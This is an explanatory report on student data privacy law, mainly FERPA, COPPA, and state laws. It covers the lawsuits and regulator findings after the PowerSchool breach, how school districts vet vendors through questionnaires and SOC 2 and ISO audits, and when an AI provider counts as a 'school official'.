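Disclosure can hurt a student even without fraud, and that harm doesn't show up in a credit file. A classmate might learn of a diagnosis, or an employer might see an old discipline note. For some students, the Ontario records included the names of people allowed to collect them from school, which could help a parent trying to get around a custody order. Some records also gave place of birth and residency status, which could expose a family to threats about immigration even if it had done nothing wrong. These dangers are plausible and serious,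 but their frequency is unknown. Victims may never learn where the information came from, and those in the most danger have good reason to keep quiet.

### What credit monitoring can do for a child

Credit monitoring tracks a person's credit file and alerts them when somebody applies for a loan or opens an account in their name. It doesn't prevent the application, but an early warning makes the damage easier to repair. A child as young as Josie normally has no file to monitor. The offer in PowerSchool's letter reflected this, with two years of identity protection for students of any age but credit monitoring only for adults.

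Identity protection usually means searching criminal marketplaces for a person's details and helping them recover from fraud. This can be useful at any age, but its short duration is a problem. *ETS系統遭入侵 加州數百萬學生資料被竊* (Wang, 2026), an article in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily, reported that people affected by the ETS breach could get 24 months of protection free. Josie's coverage would end when she was eleven, about seven years before she was likely to apply for credit.

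American parents can get longer protection from a credit freeze, which stops most lenders from seeing a child's file and so from approving a new account. Federal law lets parents set up a freeze for free for a child under 16 at each of the three main credit bureaus, which create a file in order to freeze it. The freeze lasts until someone lifts it, but it doesn't prevent fraud that involves no credit check, such as a false claim for medical treatment.

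For a family hiding from a violent relative, an exposed address is a more urgent problem than damaged credit. They need to know quickly that their address was in the files so that they can warn the school, change who may collect the child or, in the worst case, move.

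## What student privacy law requires and who enforces it

The US state a school is in largely determines how soon families hear about a theft of student data and whether anyone is penalized for it. The main federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) of 1974, binds schools rather than the companies that hold their records, and it doesn't require anyone to tell families about a breach. A second federal law covers companies that collect data online from children under 13, and many states have added security rules, deadlines and penalties for vendors. Families can't sue under most of these laws, so the private suits against PowerSchool rely heavily on older negligence and contract law. Canadian school boards are subject to provincial law instead.

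### FERPA and the "school official" exception

FERPA applies to schools and districts that receive money from programmes run by the US Secretary of Education, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. That covers almost every public school and few private ones. Parents have the right to see their child's education records, ask for corrections and, with exceptions, decide who else sees them. These rights pass to the student at 18 or on starting college.

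An education record is a record that relates directly to a student and is kept by a school or someone acting for it. Josie Pruitt's dyslexia plan is therefore an education record even when it is stored on a vendor's server. Other data is harder to classify. In Owasso v. Falvo (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a test paper wasn't an education record while a classmate was marking it, and suggested that Congress had in mind files held by a central custodian such as a registrar. By that reasoning, a log of how many minutes Josie spent on each page of a reading app might not be an education record.

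Schools normally need a parent's written consent before they disclose these records. Cody Venzke, a civil liberties lawyer who testified to a House committee in 2025, counted 16 exceptions. Vendors mostly rely on the one for "school officials", which also covers teachers and nurses. The Education Department extended it to contractors in a 2008 rule, the Federal Register's *Family Educational Rights and Privacy* (2008). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Who Exactly IS a "School Official" Anyway?* describes this as official recognition of what schools were already doing. The U.S. Department of Education's *Who is a “school official” under FERPA?* and the department's *Frequently Asked Questions* set out the conditions:

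- The vendor does a job for which the school would otherwise use employees.
- The school has direct control over how the vendor uses and maintains the records.
- The vendor uses the records only for the purpose for which the school disclosed them, and follows FERPA's limits on passing them on.
- The vendor fits the description of a school official in the notice the school sends parents each year.

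In practice, a school usually establishes "direct control" through a contract, which is less demanding than the phrase suggests. Illuminate's districts had contracts that gave them this control, but the company broke the terms on encryption and deletion.

FERPA also sets few security requirements. The U.S. Department of Education's *Data Security* says that the law requires "reasonable methods" to safeguard records but no specific security controls. Even that may overstate the duty, because the regulation it cites is about limiting school officials to the records they have a legitimate reason to see. The regulation doesn't mention MFA, encryption or logs. After a breach, FERPA requires a school to record the disclosure with the student's file but not to notify anyone, as EdTech Magazine (2025) explained to universities. Parents would learn of the breach this way only if they asked to see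 the file.

### What happens to a school that breaks FERPA

The Education Department's Student Privacy Policy Office investigates FERPA complaints. If it finds a violation, it must first try to get the school to comply voluntarily. If that fails, it can withhold federal money, but the department has never done so. The threat isn't very credible, since the cut would fall on the students whose privacy the school had failed to protect. The department can also make a district deny a vendor access to its records for at least five years if the vendor "permits" an outsider to see them improperly, but it is doubtful whether a vendor does so when a criminal steals a password.

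Parents can't sue to enforce FERPA. In Gonzaga University v. Doe (2002), a former student sued because his university had told state officials about an allegation of sexual misconduct against him, and a jury awarded him $450,000 for the FERPA violation. The Supreme Court overturned that part of the award. It reasoned that Congress wrote FERPA to instruct the Secretary of Education on which institutions to fund, and did not give individual students a right they could enforce in court. The funding rule also applies to schools with a "policy or practice" of improper disclosure, and a single theft by a hacker does not easily fit that description.

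The department now has fewer people to enforce the law. In March 2025 it announced cuts that would remove nearly half its staff, and in July the Supreme Court let them go ahead while a legal challenge continued. It is unclear how many people still work on FERPA complaints. The office still does some enforcement. In the same month as the cuts were announced, it opened FERPA investigations into the education departments of California and Maine over whether schools were keeping information about children's gender identity from their parents. A parent's complaint about a vendor's security will probably get less attention.

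The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA) applies more narrowly, to surveys that ask students about subjects such as religion, family income, mental health or sexual behaviour. Depending on who funds the survey and whether it is compulsory, the school must get a parent's consent or let the parent opt out. The department can also withhold or end funding under this law, following the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017). The PPRA can keep sensitive answers from reaching a vendor, but it sets no security standard for the answers a vendor receives.

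### COPPA and the Federal Trade Commission

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) binds companies directly. It covers commercial websites and apps that target children under 13, and others whose operators know they are collecting a child's data. The operator normally needs a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the data. The FTC can seek more than $50,000 per violation. State attorneys general can also sue, but parents can't.

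The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. A company must now have a written security programme, put somebody in charge of it, assess its risks at least once a year and test its safeguards. Before giving children's data to another company, it must take reasonable steps to check that the recipient can protect the data, and must get the recipient's written assurance that it will. It can't keep children's data indefinitely, and it must publish a policy explaining why it keeps the data and when it will delete it. Illuminate accepted similar duties in its settlement with the FTC, but the COPPA rule applies to every covered company, whether or not it has had a breach. The rule doesn't require a company to tell anyone about a breach.

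COPPA also misses much of the most sensitive data, because it covers only information that a company collects online from a child. Josie's reading app collects her answers and voice that way. But a clerk entered her asthma, custody notes and home address into the student information system, so COPPA probably doesn't protect them there.

The law is still unsettled on whether a school can consent for parents. A teacher who assigns an app to 25 nine-year-olds can't easily collect 25 verifiable consents. The FTC's longstanding guidance lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. In 2024 the FTC proposed adding this to the rule, but it left the provision out of the final version because the Education Department was planning to revise FERPA's regulations and the two sets of rules might have conflicted. Schools and vendors therefore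 still depend on guidance, which a court doesn't have to follow.

A separate class action in California, over PowerSchool's commercial use of student data, shows why a vendor can't safely assume that a district's signature protects it from parents' claims. ParentMap quotes the judge, James Donato, as writing that collecting data for the company's own benefit without parental notice or consent, as alleged, could be "highly offensive to a reasonable person". He was assessing only whether the privacy claims were plausible, and was not applying COPPA.

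The FTC's broader power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The FTC used it against Illuminate. A practice is deceptive if it misleads customers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Weak security in school software fits the unfairness test well, because a child can't choose another student information system. But Section 5 and COPPA generally exclude genuine nonprofits, so the FTC probably has no authority over ETS, which lost the California test files, or the College Board, which runs the SAT.

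### Four state models

States have filled some of these gaps in different ways. California mainly restricts what companies may do with student data, New York regulates any contractor that receives it, and Illinois and Connecticut rely more on the written agreement between the vendor and the district.

| State and main law | Whom it binds | Main demands | Deadline for notice of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
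| California: K-12 Pupil Online Personal Information Protection Act (KOPIPA) | Operators of services designed and marketed for schools | No targeted advertising, sale of student data or profiling for non-school purposes; reasonable security; deletion when the school asks | None in this law; a separate law requires contracts with districts to describe how families will hear |
| New York: Education Law 2-d | Districts, and contractors that receive student data from them | Security that follows a national standard; encryption; no sale or marketing use; a parents' bill of rights in each contract | Contractor tells the district within 7 days; district tells the state within 10 and families within 60 |
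| Illinois: Student Online Personal Protection Act (SOPPA) | Operators of school services, and schools | A written agreement; security that meets industry standards; public lists of vendors and larger breaches | Operator tells the school within 30 days; school tells parents within 30 more |
| Connecticut: Student Data Privacy Law | Contractors, operators of school services, and school boards | A contract with required terms on ownership, use, security and deletion | Contractor tells the board within 30 days, or 60 for basic directory information; board tells families within two business days |

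New York has by far the shortest deadline for vendors, but a family there could lawfully go untold for 67 days after the vendor discovers the breach. The limit is about 60 days in Illinois and little more than a month in Connecticut, unless only directory information is involved. These deadlines all start when somebody discovers or confirms the breach, so they would not have shortened the 18 weeks in which ETS failed to notice the copying.

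Every state also has a general breach notification law. Since January 2026, California's has given businesses 30 days, with some exceptions, to notify the people affected. But these laws usually cover only certain data, such as a name combined with a Social Security number or medical details, so a stolen list of names, reading levels and discipline notes may not trigger them. Laws written for schools matter most for data like this, which could humiliate a child even though it is useless for bank fraud.

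State officials enforce all four laws. California and Illinois treat violations as unlawful business practices, and their attorneys general can sue over them. In New York, a contractor that fails to give notice faces a penalty of $5,000 or up to $10 per affected person, whichever is greater, subject to a cap. The state can also bar it from accessing student data for up to five years. New York's law also covers nonprofits such as the College Board, which paid the state $750,000 in 2024 to settle claims that it had shared and sold students' information.

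Connecticut's approach depends more on districts doing the paperwork. A contract without the required terms can become void if the vendor won't add them. A district therefore has some leverage before it hands over any data, but only if its staff read the contract.

### Example: a small reading app in Illinois

Suppose Josie's district is in Illinois, and the for-profit company behind her reading app discovers that somebody has copied its database. The company, which has five employees, had signed a written agreement with the district, as SOPPA requires. It held Josie's name, grade level, teacher, reading scores and recordings of her reading aloud.

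If the company confirms the breach on 1 March, it must tell the district by 31 March. If the district is told on 31 March, it has until 30 April to tell Josie's parents. The company doesn't have to notify the parents itself. Illinois's general breach law probably doesn't apply, because a name and a reading score aren't on its list of protected data, but it could if the thief also took email addresses with their passwords.

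A breach doesn't automatically make the company liable for a fine. If its security fell below SOPPA's standard or its notice came late, the Illinois Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $50,000, or more if the company meant to defraud anyone. The FTC could act under COPPA if the company had no written security programme or had kept recordings it no longer needed. A company this small might be unable to pay much. In a 2023 COPPA case against Edmodo, a classroom platform, the FTC suspended the $6 million penalty because Edmodo couldn't afford it. The district faces only a remote risk of losing federal funding under FERPA.

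The district can sue the company for breaking the agreement. SOPPA requires that agreement to specify how they will split the costs of a breach that is the company's fault. Josie's parents can't sue under FERPA, COPPA or SOPPA, so they would need another legal basis for a lawsuit.

One option is to argue that the company was negligent. In 2010 an Illinois appeals court ruled, in a case about Chicago's public schools, that there was no general duty to protect personal information. Another panel recognised such a duty in 2023, after legislators had strengthened the state's data security law. Illinois's biometric privacy law might also allow a suit if the app turned Josie's recordings into a voiceprint, a measurement that can identify her, but an ordinary recording doesn't count as one.

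Her parents could also try to enforce the district's contract. A Chicago student tried this in a suit over Naviance, PowerSchool's college-planning platform, which allegedly let the analytics company Heap record what students did on the site. The case was about tracking, not a breach. Judge Jorge Alonso of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let the contract claim continue in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) because PowerSchool had agreed to provide a service directly to students and to protect their data. He did not decide whether students were merely users with no rights under the contract.

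Alonso also let a claim proceed under the Illinois School Student Records Act, which allows people to seek damages for wilful or negligent violations. But he decided only that it was too early to reject the claim on the ground that the conduct took place outside Illinois, so his ruling is weak evidence that the Act covers vendors. He dismissed the constitutional claims against PowerSchool because handling student data under a school contract doesn't make a company part of the government.

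Even if the parents found a valid claim, they would have to show how the breach had harmed them. They may well decide it isn't worth suing a company of five people over reading scores.

### Texas and the private suits against PowerSchool

Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025 over the loss of records of more than 800,000 of the state's students and teachers. The Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* accuses the company of misleading schools for years about its security. The petition relies on state laws against deceptive trade practices and identity theft, according to a statement by the Attorney General, so it avoids the weaknesses of FERPA. The case appears to be undecided.

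The private suits over the PowerSchool breach are much larger. The Record's *Texas sues PowerSchool for breach exposing the data of students and teachers* reported that the breach had affected about 6,500 of the company's 18,000 customers. When the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation issued its *Transfer Order* (2025), there were 32 suits before it and 23 related ones. The panel sent them to Judge Roger Benitez in San Diego, who handles individuals' claims separately from school districts' claims.

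Bloomberg Law's *Bain Struggles to Dismiss PowerSchool User Data Breach Claims* (2026) reported that Benitez issued four orders on 18 March 2026 that let much of both groups' cases go ahead. At this stage a judge takes the facts in a complaint as true and asks whether they could support a claim, so the orders don't establish that PowerSchool did anything wrong.

| Defendant | Claims by individuals | Claims by school districts |
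|---|---|---|
| PowerSchool | Negligence, deceit, breach of fiduciary duty and several California privacy and consumer claims continue | Breach of contract continues |
| Bain Capital, its majority owner | Negligence and unfair competition continue; the California Consumer Privacy Act and negligent supervision claims fail | Dismissed for lack of jurisdiction; the districts have since filed a new complaint |
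| Movate, its support contractor | Negligence, negligent supervision and breach of fiduciary duty continue | At least some claims by one group of districts continue |

The details about PowerSchool and the districts come from two plaintiffs' law firms, Labaton Keller Sucharow (*In re PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. and PowerSchool Group, LLC Customer Security Breach*) and KTMC (*PowerSchool Holdings, Inc*). The rulings on Movate came a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026).

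The claim against Bain is the most unusual, because investors are seldom held responsible for a breach at a company they own. The individuals allege that Bain made PowerSchool cut at least 5 percent of its workforce and move security and IT work to contractors abroad, including Movate, whose employee's login the attacker used. In the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant Bain Capital's Motion* (2026), Benitez found it plausible that Bain had done more than an ordinary investor does. He rejected the consumer privacy claim because an investment firm doesn't collect student data.

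Proving that the move abroad caused the breach may be harder. The move could explain whose password the attacker had, but the customer support portal would have accepted an American employee's password too. PowerSchool had said that the portal was too old to support MFA, which suggests that the weakness existed before Bain took over. The plaintiffs have a stronger argument if they can show that Bain's cuts prevented PowerSchool from fixing the weakness. Both sides are now gathering evidence, which may also test the complaint's allegation that somebody was already taking data on 4 September 2024, more than three months before the main theft.

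Part of Benitez's ruling could help parents win negligence cases using laws such as COPPA, which they can't enforce directly. New York recognises a claim called negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law can itself count as negligence. PowerSchool argued that the plaintiffs couldn't base this claim on federal laws that don't let individuals sue. Courts applying New York law have reached different conclusions on this, and Benitez sided with the plaintiffs.

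A claim under California's medical confidentiality law also survived against PowerSchool, according to Labaton Keller Sucharow. California made a similar argument against Illuminate, but that case settled before a judge ruled on it. The law allows $1,000 per person without proof of loss, so it could be very expensive for a company that holds health notes on millions of children. But California appeals courts have required plaintiffs to show that somebody viewed their records, which would be hard to prove for so many people.

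Without a fixed sum like that, families who win may receive little. Law360's *Accellion Defeats Bid To Expand Classes In Data Breach Suit* reports that a California judge limited the class to nominal damages, a token amount, in a case over a breach at a software vendor. In July 2026 the judge refused to change this, even though the plaintiffs had brought in a new damages expert.

In October 2026 a Florida judge let negligence and contract claims over the Kaplan breach go ahead but blocked, for now, a claim under California's privacy law, according to Law360's *EdTech Provider Kaplan Must Face Trimmed Data Breach Suit*.

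The PowerSchool breach suits were still pending in early November 2026, according to Haimson (2026) in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little*. Two other PowerSchool settlements resolve separate claims. PowerSchool and Chicago's schools agreed to pay $17.25 million over the Naviance tracking claims while denying liability (Government Technology, *PowerSchool, Chicago Schools Agree to Pay $17.25M Settlement*). Up to 10 million families could share that money, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), and if all of them did, each would get about $1.73 before legal fees. The other settlement, for $26.5 million, is with former shareholders over the sale to Bain (KTMC, *PowerSchool Holdings, Inc. (Vista Equity Partners Management)*).

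A district may still depend on a vendor it is suing. Memphis-Shelby County Schools, which had paid PowerSchool $21 million over 12 years, sued the company for negligence and breach of contract, Cybersecurity Dive reported. While the suit continued, the district's board voted unanimously to renew a $2.4 million contract with PowerSchool, according to ParentMap.

### When is an AI provider a school official?

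FERPA's regulations don't mention AI, so an AI provider has to meet the same conditions as any other vendor. How those conditions apply is partly a matter of interpretation, but it seems to depend mostly on who chose the AI and on what terms.

| Who brings in the AI | Is the provider a school official? | What else may bind the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The district, under a contract | Probably, if the contract gives the district control of the records | The contract and some state student privacy laws |
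| A teacher, with a personal account | Probably not | Its own terms and the FTC Act |
| A parent | No | Its own terms and the FTC Act |
| A student under 13 | No | COPPA, if the service targets children or the provider knows the user's age |
| An older student | No | Its own terms, the FTC Act and general state privacy laws |

Teachers' use of personal accounts is the most likely way for a school to break FERPA without noticing. If Josie's teacher pastes her dyslexia plan into a personal chatbot account to draft a progress report, the school has probably disclosed an education record to a company it doesn't control. Deleting Josie's name may not be enough, because FERPA also protects details that would let a reasonable person in the school community identify her. She may be the only nine-year-old in the school who has asthma and dyslexia and arrived in August.

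Even with a contract, the provider may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them. That allows it to draft a report for Josie's teacher, but probably not to train a general model for other customers on her identifiable records. The FTC took a similar view when it amended the COPPA rule, explaining that giving children's data to another company to train AI isn't integral to a service and needs separate parental consent.

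A vendor can also add AI to a product the district already uses, through a feature that sends students' text to another company. The Naviance case raised much the same problem. PowerSchool argued that its contract allowed it to share data with subcontractors such as Heap, and the student replied that Heap had collected far more than the contract allowed. Alonso let the claim continue without deciding who was right. A district that wants to avoid this argument should name the AI companies in the contract and say what data each may receive.

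State laws may treat the same AI product differently. California's and Illinois's limits on operators cover services designed and marketed for schools, and generally exclude products for a general audience. An ordinary chatbot could therefore fall outside them even if students use it for homework. New York's law applies to contractors that receive student data from a district, so it could cover a general-purpose AI company that signs a contract with one.

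### A parent's or student's own agent

FERPA gives Josie's mother the right to see her daughter's records and doesn't restrict what she does with them. If she lets an AI agent log in to the parent portal with her password, the school has arguably disclosed the records only to her. The agent's provider may hold a copy, but it has no agreement with the district and no duty under FERPA to protect or delete it. COPPA probably doesn't apply either, because the data came from a parent rather than a child.

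If the agent instead asks the school to send the records directly to the agent's provider, the school would need the mother's signed and dated consent, which must identify the records, the purpose and the recipient. A general permission to "handle school admin", given to the agent in an app, probably wouldn't meet that standard.

A student's account often shows other people's data, so an AI agent that a 15-year-old lets into the learning management system could read classmates' names, discussion posts and messages. Those classmates and their parents haven't consented to this, and the student can't consent for them. FERPA doesn't bind the student, so the district would have to rely on its own rules for using the system and on settings that limit what each account can see.

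## How districts check vendors, and what the checks miss

Before a district lets a vendor hold student data, it usually vets the company by reviewing its answers to a questionnaire, its contract terms and sometimes an outside auditor's report. Vetting can screen out vendors that won't make basic promises, but it is much worse at showing whether vendors keep them, because most of the evidence comes from the vendors themselves. PowerSchool had signed detailed security terms and held well-known certifications, yet one support worker's password was enough to open its customers' databases.

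### From a teacher's request to a questionnaire

Suppose Josie Pruitt's teacher wants to use the reading app, and her district has a full vetting process. The teacher fills in a form explaining what the app is for, who will use it and whether students need accounts. A curriculum specialist judges whether the app is worth using, and someone in IT looks at the data. They may find that the district already pays for a similar product, so Josie's name doesn't have to go to another company.

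Districts need an inventory that lists the products in use, the data each one holds and the date each contract ends. A district can assemble one from purchase records, the rostering service's connections and browser logs, but each source has gaps. Purchase records leave out free tools. The rostering service doesn't show apps where teachers type in names by hand. Browser logs show that somebody opened a site, but not whether the site keeps a record about a child.

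The next check is a questionnaire. CoSN, the association of school technology leaders, offers districts a standard one, the K-12 Community Vendor Assessment Tool, for use in tenders and purchase decisions. Such questionnaires typically cover encryption, logins, subcontractors and past breaches. A common form saves small vendors from answering different questions for every district.

A badly worded question can get a true but useless answer. If a district had asked PowerSchool in 2024 whether it required MFA, the company could have truthfully replied that its policy required MFA on every system that supported it, even though the support portal didn't. Even after the breach, when Alberta's Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner asked why the portal had relied on a password alone, PowerSchool answered that such controls "varied across PowerSchool products and platforms". A more useful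 request would be for a list of every system from which the vendor's staff or contractors can open the district's records, with the login each one requires, because a vendor could still get the list wrong but would find it harder to answer vaguely.

CoSN's *U.S. State of EdTech 2026* (2026) surveyed 607 districts. About 55 percent required vendors to provide information on their products' safety, and 31 percent required nothing on safety or the survey's four other measures of quality. EdSurge's *School IT Officials Worried About AI Adoption, Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes Kim Whitman of the campaign group Smartphone Free Childhood US, who said nobody was confirming that school products were "safe, effective and legal" and that a district's IT director couldn't possibly do it. Her claim that nobody was doing so is slightly too broad, because auditors and certifiers check parts of some products.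 But a district that relies on a questionnaire mostly has to trust the vendor's own answers.

### How one district can adopt another's contract

If the app passes review, the district needs a data privacy agreement, which sets out how the vendor may use student data, how it must protect that data and when it must delete it. Negotiating each agreement from scratch would take both sides a long time, so many US districts use a standard one from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of districts, state bodies and vendors. The consortium published its first national version in 2020, with a common set of terms, a list of the data each product collects and supplements for state laws.

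One district can take over another's terms in four steps:

1. A district and a vendor sign the agreement.
2. The vendor also signs an attachment, the General Offer of Privacy Terms, which extends the same terms to other districts in the state.
3. The first district posts the agreement in the consortium's public database.
4. Josie's district finds it there, signs the acceptance and sends it to the vendor.

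The offer doesn't cover price. The vendor can withdraw it after three years, or sooner if the law or the product changes significantly. The offer helps a small district by giving it terms that a much larger one may have negotiated, but the small district also gets the first district's mistakes. If that district let the reading app collect birth dates it didn't need, the schedule will allow Josie's district to send them too. And a reviewer who sees 40 districts on the list may assume that at least one of them checked the company's security, even though all 40 may have signed without checking.

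The 2020 version of the terms requires a vendor to report a breach within 72 hours of confirming it, but the vendor may take weeks to confirm it. The terms also let a district audit the vendor's security once a year, with ten business days' notice. Few districts have anyone who could carry out that audit, or record an app's traffic to check what it collects, as Keith and colleagues did in Utah.

### Privacy seals and ratings

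A reviewer short of time may look for a seal or rating instead. CoSN has pointed districts to four programmes, which check rather different things:

| Programme | What it mainly checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Privacy Program | A product's published privacy policies | Whether the company follows them |
| iKeepSafe | A product's compliance with particular privacy laws, for a fee from the vendor | Weaknesses in support tools and internal systems |
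| 1EdTech TrustEd Apps | Privacy terms and use of common data standards | How well the company protects its own network |
| Project Unicorn | How well products exchange data with one another | Security, which is not its purpose |

A poor rating is often more informative than a good one. If a company's own policy allows it to sell student data, the district can reject the product without checking further. A good rating may only mean that the policy was carefully written. Illuminate, for example, had signed the Student Privacy Pledge years before its breach.

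### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 examine

Security certifications go further, because an outside auditor examines evidence from inside the company. Vendors most often cite SOC 2, a type of report designed by the professional body for American accountants, and ISO 27001, an international standard.

For a SOC 2 report, a company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and an auditor tests those controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often a year. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

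ISO 27001 is a standard for how a company manages security. The company must assess its risks, choose controls and keep checking that they work. The standard lists possible controls, such as restricting powerful accounts, and a company can leave some out if it explains why. An auditor then certifies the management system. The certificate is useful evidence that somebody is in charge of security and follows a routine, but it doesn't mean the auditor has tried to break into every product.

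In both cases the company proposes what the audit will cover, which is reasonable because it knows its own systems and auditing all of them would be expensive. But a reader who sees "SOC 2 compliant" on a website can't tell which systems the auditor looked at.

| | PowerSchool's SOC 2 Type 2 report | PowerSchool's ISO 27001 recertification |
|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 to June 2024 | March 2024 |
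| Scope | Seven products, including the SIS | Several applications |
| Included the support portal? | No | Yes, according to PowerSchool |
| Subject | Security, availability and confidentiality | The management of security |

The SOC 2 report covered the database that held the student records but not PowerSource, the support portal an engineer could use to open them. The audit period ended 47 days before the first known use of the stolen login. A district that read the report closely might have noticed that the portal was left out, but only if its staff already knew what the portal could do.

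The ISO audit is the more troubling case if it included the PowerSource portal, as PowerSchool told Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod. Later in her report, she seems to treat the portal as outside all the assessments, but the scope lists she cites are from the SOC 2 report and a penetration test, and she doesn't list the ISO audit among the documents she received. PowerSchool's statement is therefore the best evidence available, though it is unconfirmed.

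An auditor passed a PowerSchool portal that gave access to many children's records with only a password, possibly because the portal complied with the company's own rules. The ISO control on logins refers to the company's access policy, and PowerSchool's policy required MFA only where a system supported it. This is a guess, and the auditor may not have tested the portal's login. When McLeod asked PowerSchool why its assessments had missed the risk, the company said it "was not made aware of why specific risks were not previously identified".

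These documents can still be useful to a district. PowerSchool's contracts promised customers access to its SOC 2 reports and information about its ISO certification, on certain terms. A reviewer should ask for the full report, check its dates and scope, and read the list of controls that failed the auditor's tests. The reviewer should also ask for the vendor's approved exceptions to its security policies. For example, PowerSchool's policy required written approval for any system that couldn't use the company's single login, according to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario.

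### Approval, renewal and exit

When a district approves a product, it should also decide what data the product can receive and collect. For the reading app, the district would decide that the rostering service sends Josie's name, grade level and teacher but not her birth date, and that the app can't record her voice unless the teacher needs the recordings. Someone then has to enter those decisions in the settings. If they are only recorded in an approval email, the app may get every field by default.

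Renewal is the district's best chance to recheck a vendor, because the vendor wants to be paid. The reviewer can ask for the latest audit report, compare the data the product now collects with the data listed in the original schedule, and ask about breaches and new subcontractors. If the contract renews automatically, the district loses this chance unless someone has put the renewal date in the calendar. Only 24 percent of districts told CoSN that they reviewed all licence renewals at school level, although others may review them centrally.

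Ending a vendor contract requires more care than many districts give it. An Alberta school division lost records more than three years after it had stopped using PowerSchool, even though its contract required deletion. But the contract also said PowerSchool would not dispose of the customer's confidential information until the customer confirmed in writing that nothing needed to be transferred. It isn't clear whether "confidential information" included student records. If it did, a division that sent only a letter ending the contract might have left its data with PowerSchool.

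A departing district should send a written deletion request that says whether it needs a copy of the data, ask for written confirmation, and then check whether the old login still works. It may need a copy to comply with record-keeping rules. Alberta, for example, requires school boards to keep a student's record for seven years after the student leaves, so having the vendor delete everything before the official record is saved could break that rule.

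### What the Canadian commissioners found

When the Alberta and Ontario commissioners investigated the PowerSchool breach, they looked closely at how school boards had chosen and supervised the company. In *The PowerSchool IPC report* (2025), the law firm BLG describes the Ontario report as the commissioner's most current guidance for public bodies that outsource personal data.

Alberta's commissioner asked 33 educational bodies for their security policies. Many pointed to their PowerSchool contracts instead. A few said they had policies but didn't send them, and four didn't answer her questions. Most of the policies she received had nothing about vendors. One was thorough and required any company hosting the division's data to protect it as well as the division itself would. She concluded that most of the bodies lacked adequate policies.

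She was less critical of the contracts, which promised encryption, staff training, logging, annual risk assessments and outside audits. She thought these measures would have met the legal standard if PowerSchool had carried them out, and she called the districts' reliance on them reasonable. She still found that the districts had broken the law, because Alberta treated a contractor as the public body's employee and held that body responsible for it. When one district complained that she was judging them by hindsight, she replied that highly sensitive data called for advanced protection, which included evaluating a vendor's practices and auditing them periodically.

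None of the contracts mentioned Alberta's public sector privacy law. They instead cited FERPA, which is an American law, and Canadian laws that didn't apply to Alberta school boards. One district argued that these references were good enough. McLeod disagreed, and she was right about the law, but the omission probably didn't affect the attack.

The deadline for reporting breaches had more practical effect. PowerSchool had agreed to tell customers "without delay" and within 72 hours when an outsider gained access, but it took ten days. It argued that the 72 hours began only when it had confirmed whose data was affected. McLeod rejected this because the contract tied the deadline to access by a third party, and a ransom note was plain evidence of such access. PowerSchool would have had a better argument under the consortium's 2020 wording, which counts from confirmation.

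The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario found that some Ontario school boards' contracts with PowerSchool lacked reasonable privacy and security terms. The boards also had no effective way to check whether PowerSchool was following the terms they did have. Some had collected sensitive data they didn't need or kept it far too long. Their plans for responding to a breach were inadequate or, in some cases, did not exist, so staff had to work out who should do what after the breach had happened.

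In an earlier Ontario case, York Region District School Board had the same problem with Edsby, which it used to record attendance. Ontario IPC's *IPC concludes investigation into school board’s use of cloud-based data service* found the board's contract reasonable but its oversight of the vendor's security lacking. York Region was also one of the boards that lost data in the PowerSchool breach.

### The districts' reply

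Alberta's districts accepted some of the criticism but said the commissioner was asking for things they couldn't do. One pointed out that PowerSchool had 18,000 customers, so a single Canadian district had little chance of changing its terms. Another said it had neither the technical skill nor the legal authority to inspect a vendor's data centres and networks, so it relied on contracts and certifications. A third comment was that large boards had to use PowerSchool, because no other product could send the province the data it required. If that is correct, the provincial government helped create the districts' weak bargaining position.

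The Ontario investigation supports the districts on this point. When the commissioner asked boards about PowerSchool's security, many could offer only general commitments from the company's website and passages from an industry manual. When they went back to PowerSchool, many received incomplete answers, and most said the company was reluctant to tell them anything until it had assurances about confidentiality. A district sending a routine questionnaire would probably have learned even less, since these boards were asking after a breach of their students' data and with a regulator waiting for answers.

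But some of the failures had little to do with bargaining power. A board doesn't need PowerSchool's permission to write a breach response plan, delete records it no longer needs or ask its own staff which remote connections are open. A board that knew about the setting could also have switched off remote support. Lack of technical knowledge seems a better excuse for these failures.

Both commissioners accepted that districts need help. In a joint announcement, they asked their governments to use public purchasing power to strengthen districts' position and to provide technical help in judging vendors (Alberta OIPC, *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach*, 2025). McLeod suggested that Alberta buy products on districts' behalf. She also suggested that it fund an organisation, or set up its own programme, to evaluate products and monitor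 vendors throughout their contracts. Ontario's commissioner also wanted clearer provincial guidance and cybersecurity training (CP24, *GTA school boards did not have reasonable measures*, 2025).

This is good advice, mainly because of the monitoring. A government can hire a few specialists to examine PowerSchool once, instead of leaving 33 districts to each try and mostly fail. Buying centrally is less certain to help. California chose ETS for the whole state, and its students' files were still stolen. A central buyer that negotiates strong terms and then stops monitoring the vendor has the same problem as a district, but with more children's records at risk.

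### How much work proper checks would take

Thorough checks take a lot of staff time, which helps explain why districts cut corners. Suppose a district has 300 vendors and spends six hours a year on each, including the questionnaire, the contract, the audit report and the inventory. These illustrative figures, which don't come from a survey, give 300 × 6 = 1,800 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year after holidays. Doing the same for all 2,982 tools that the average US district accesses would take about ten such employees, although many of those tools hold no student data.

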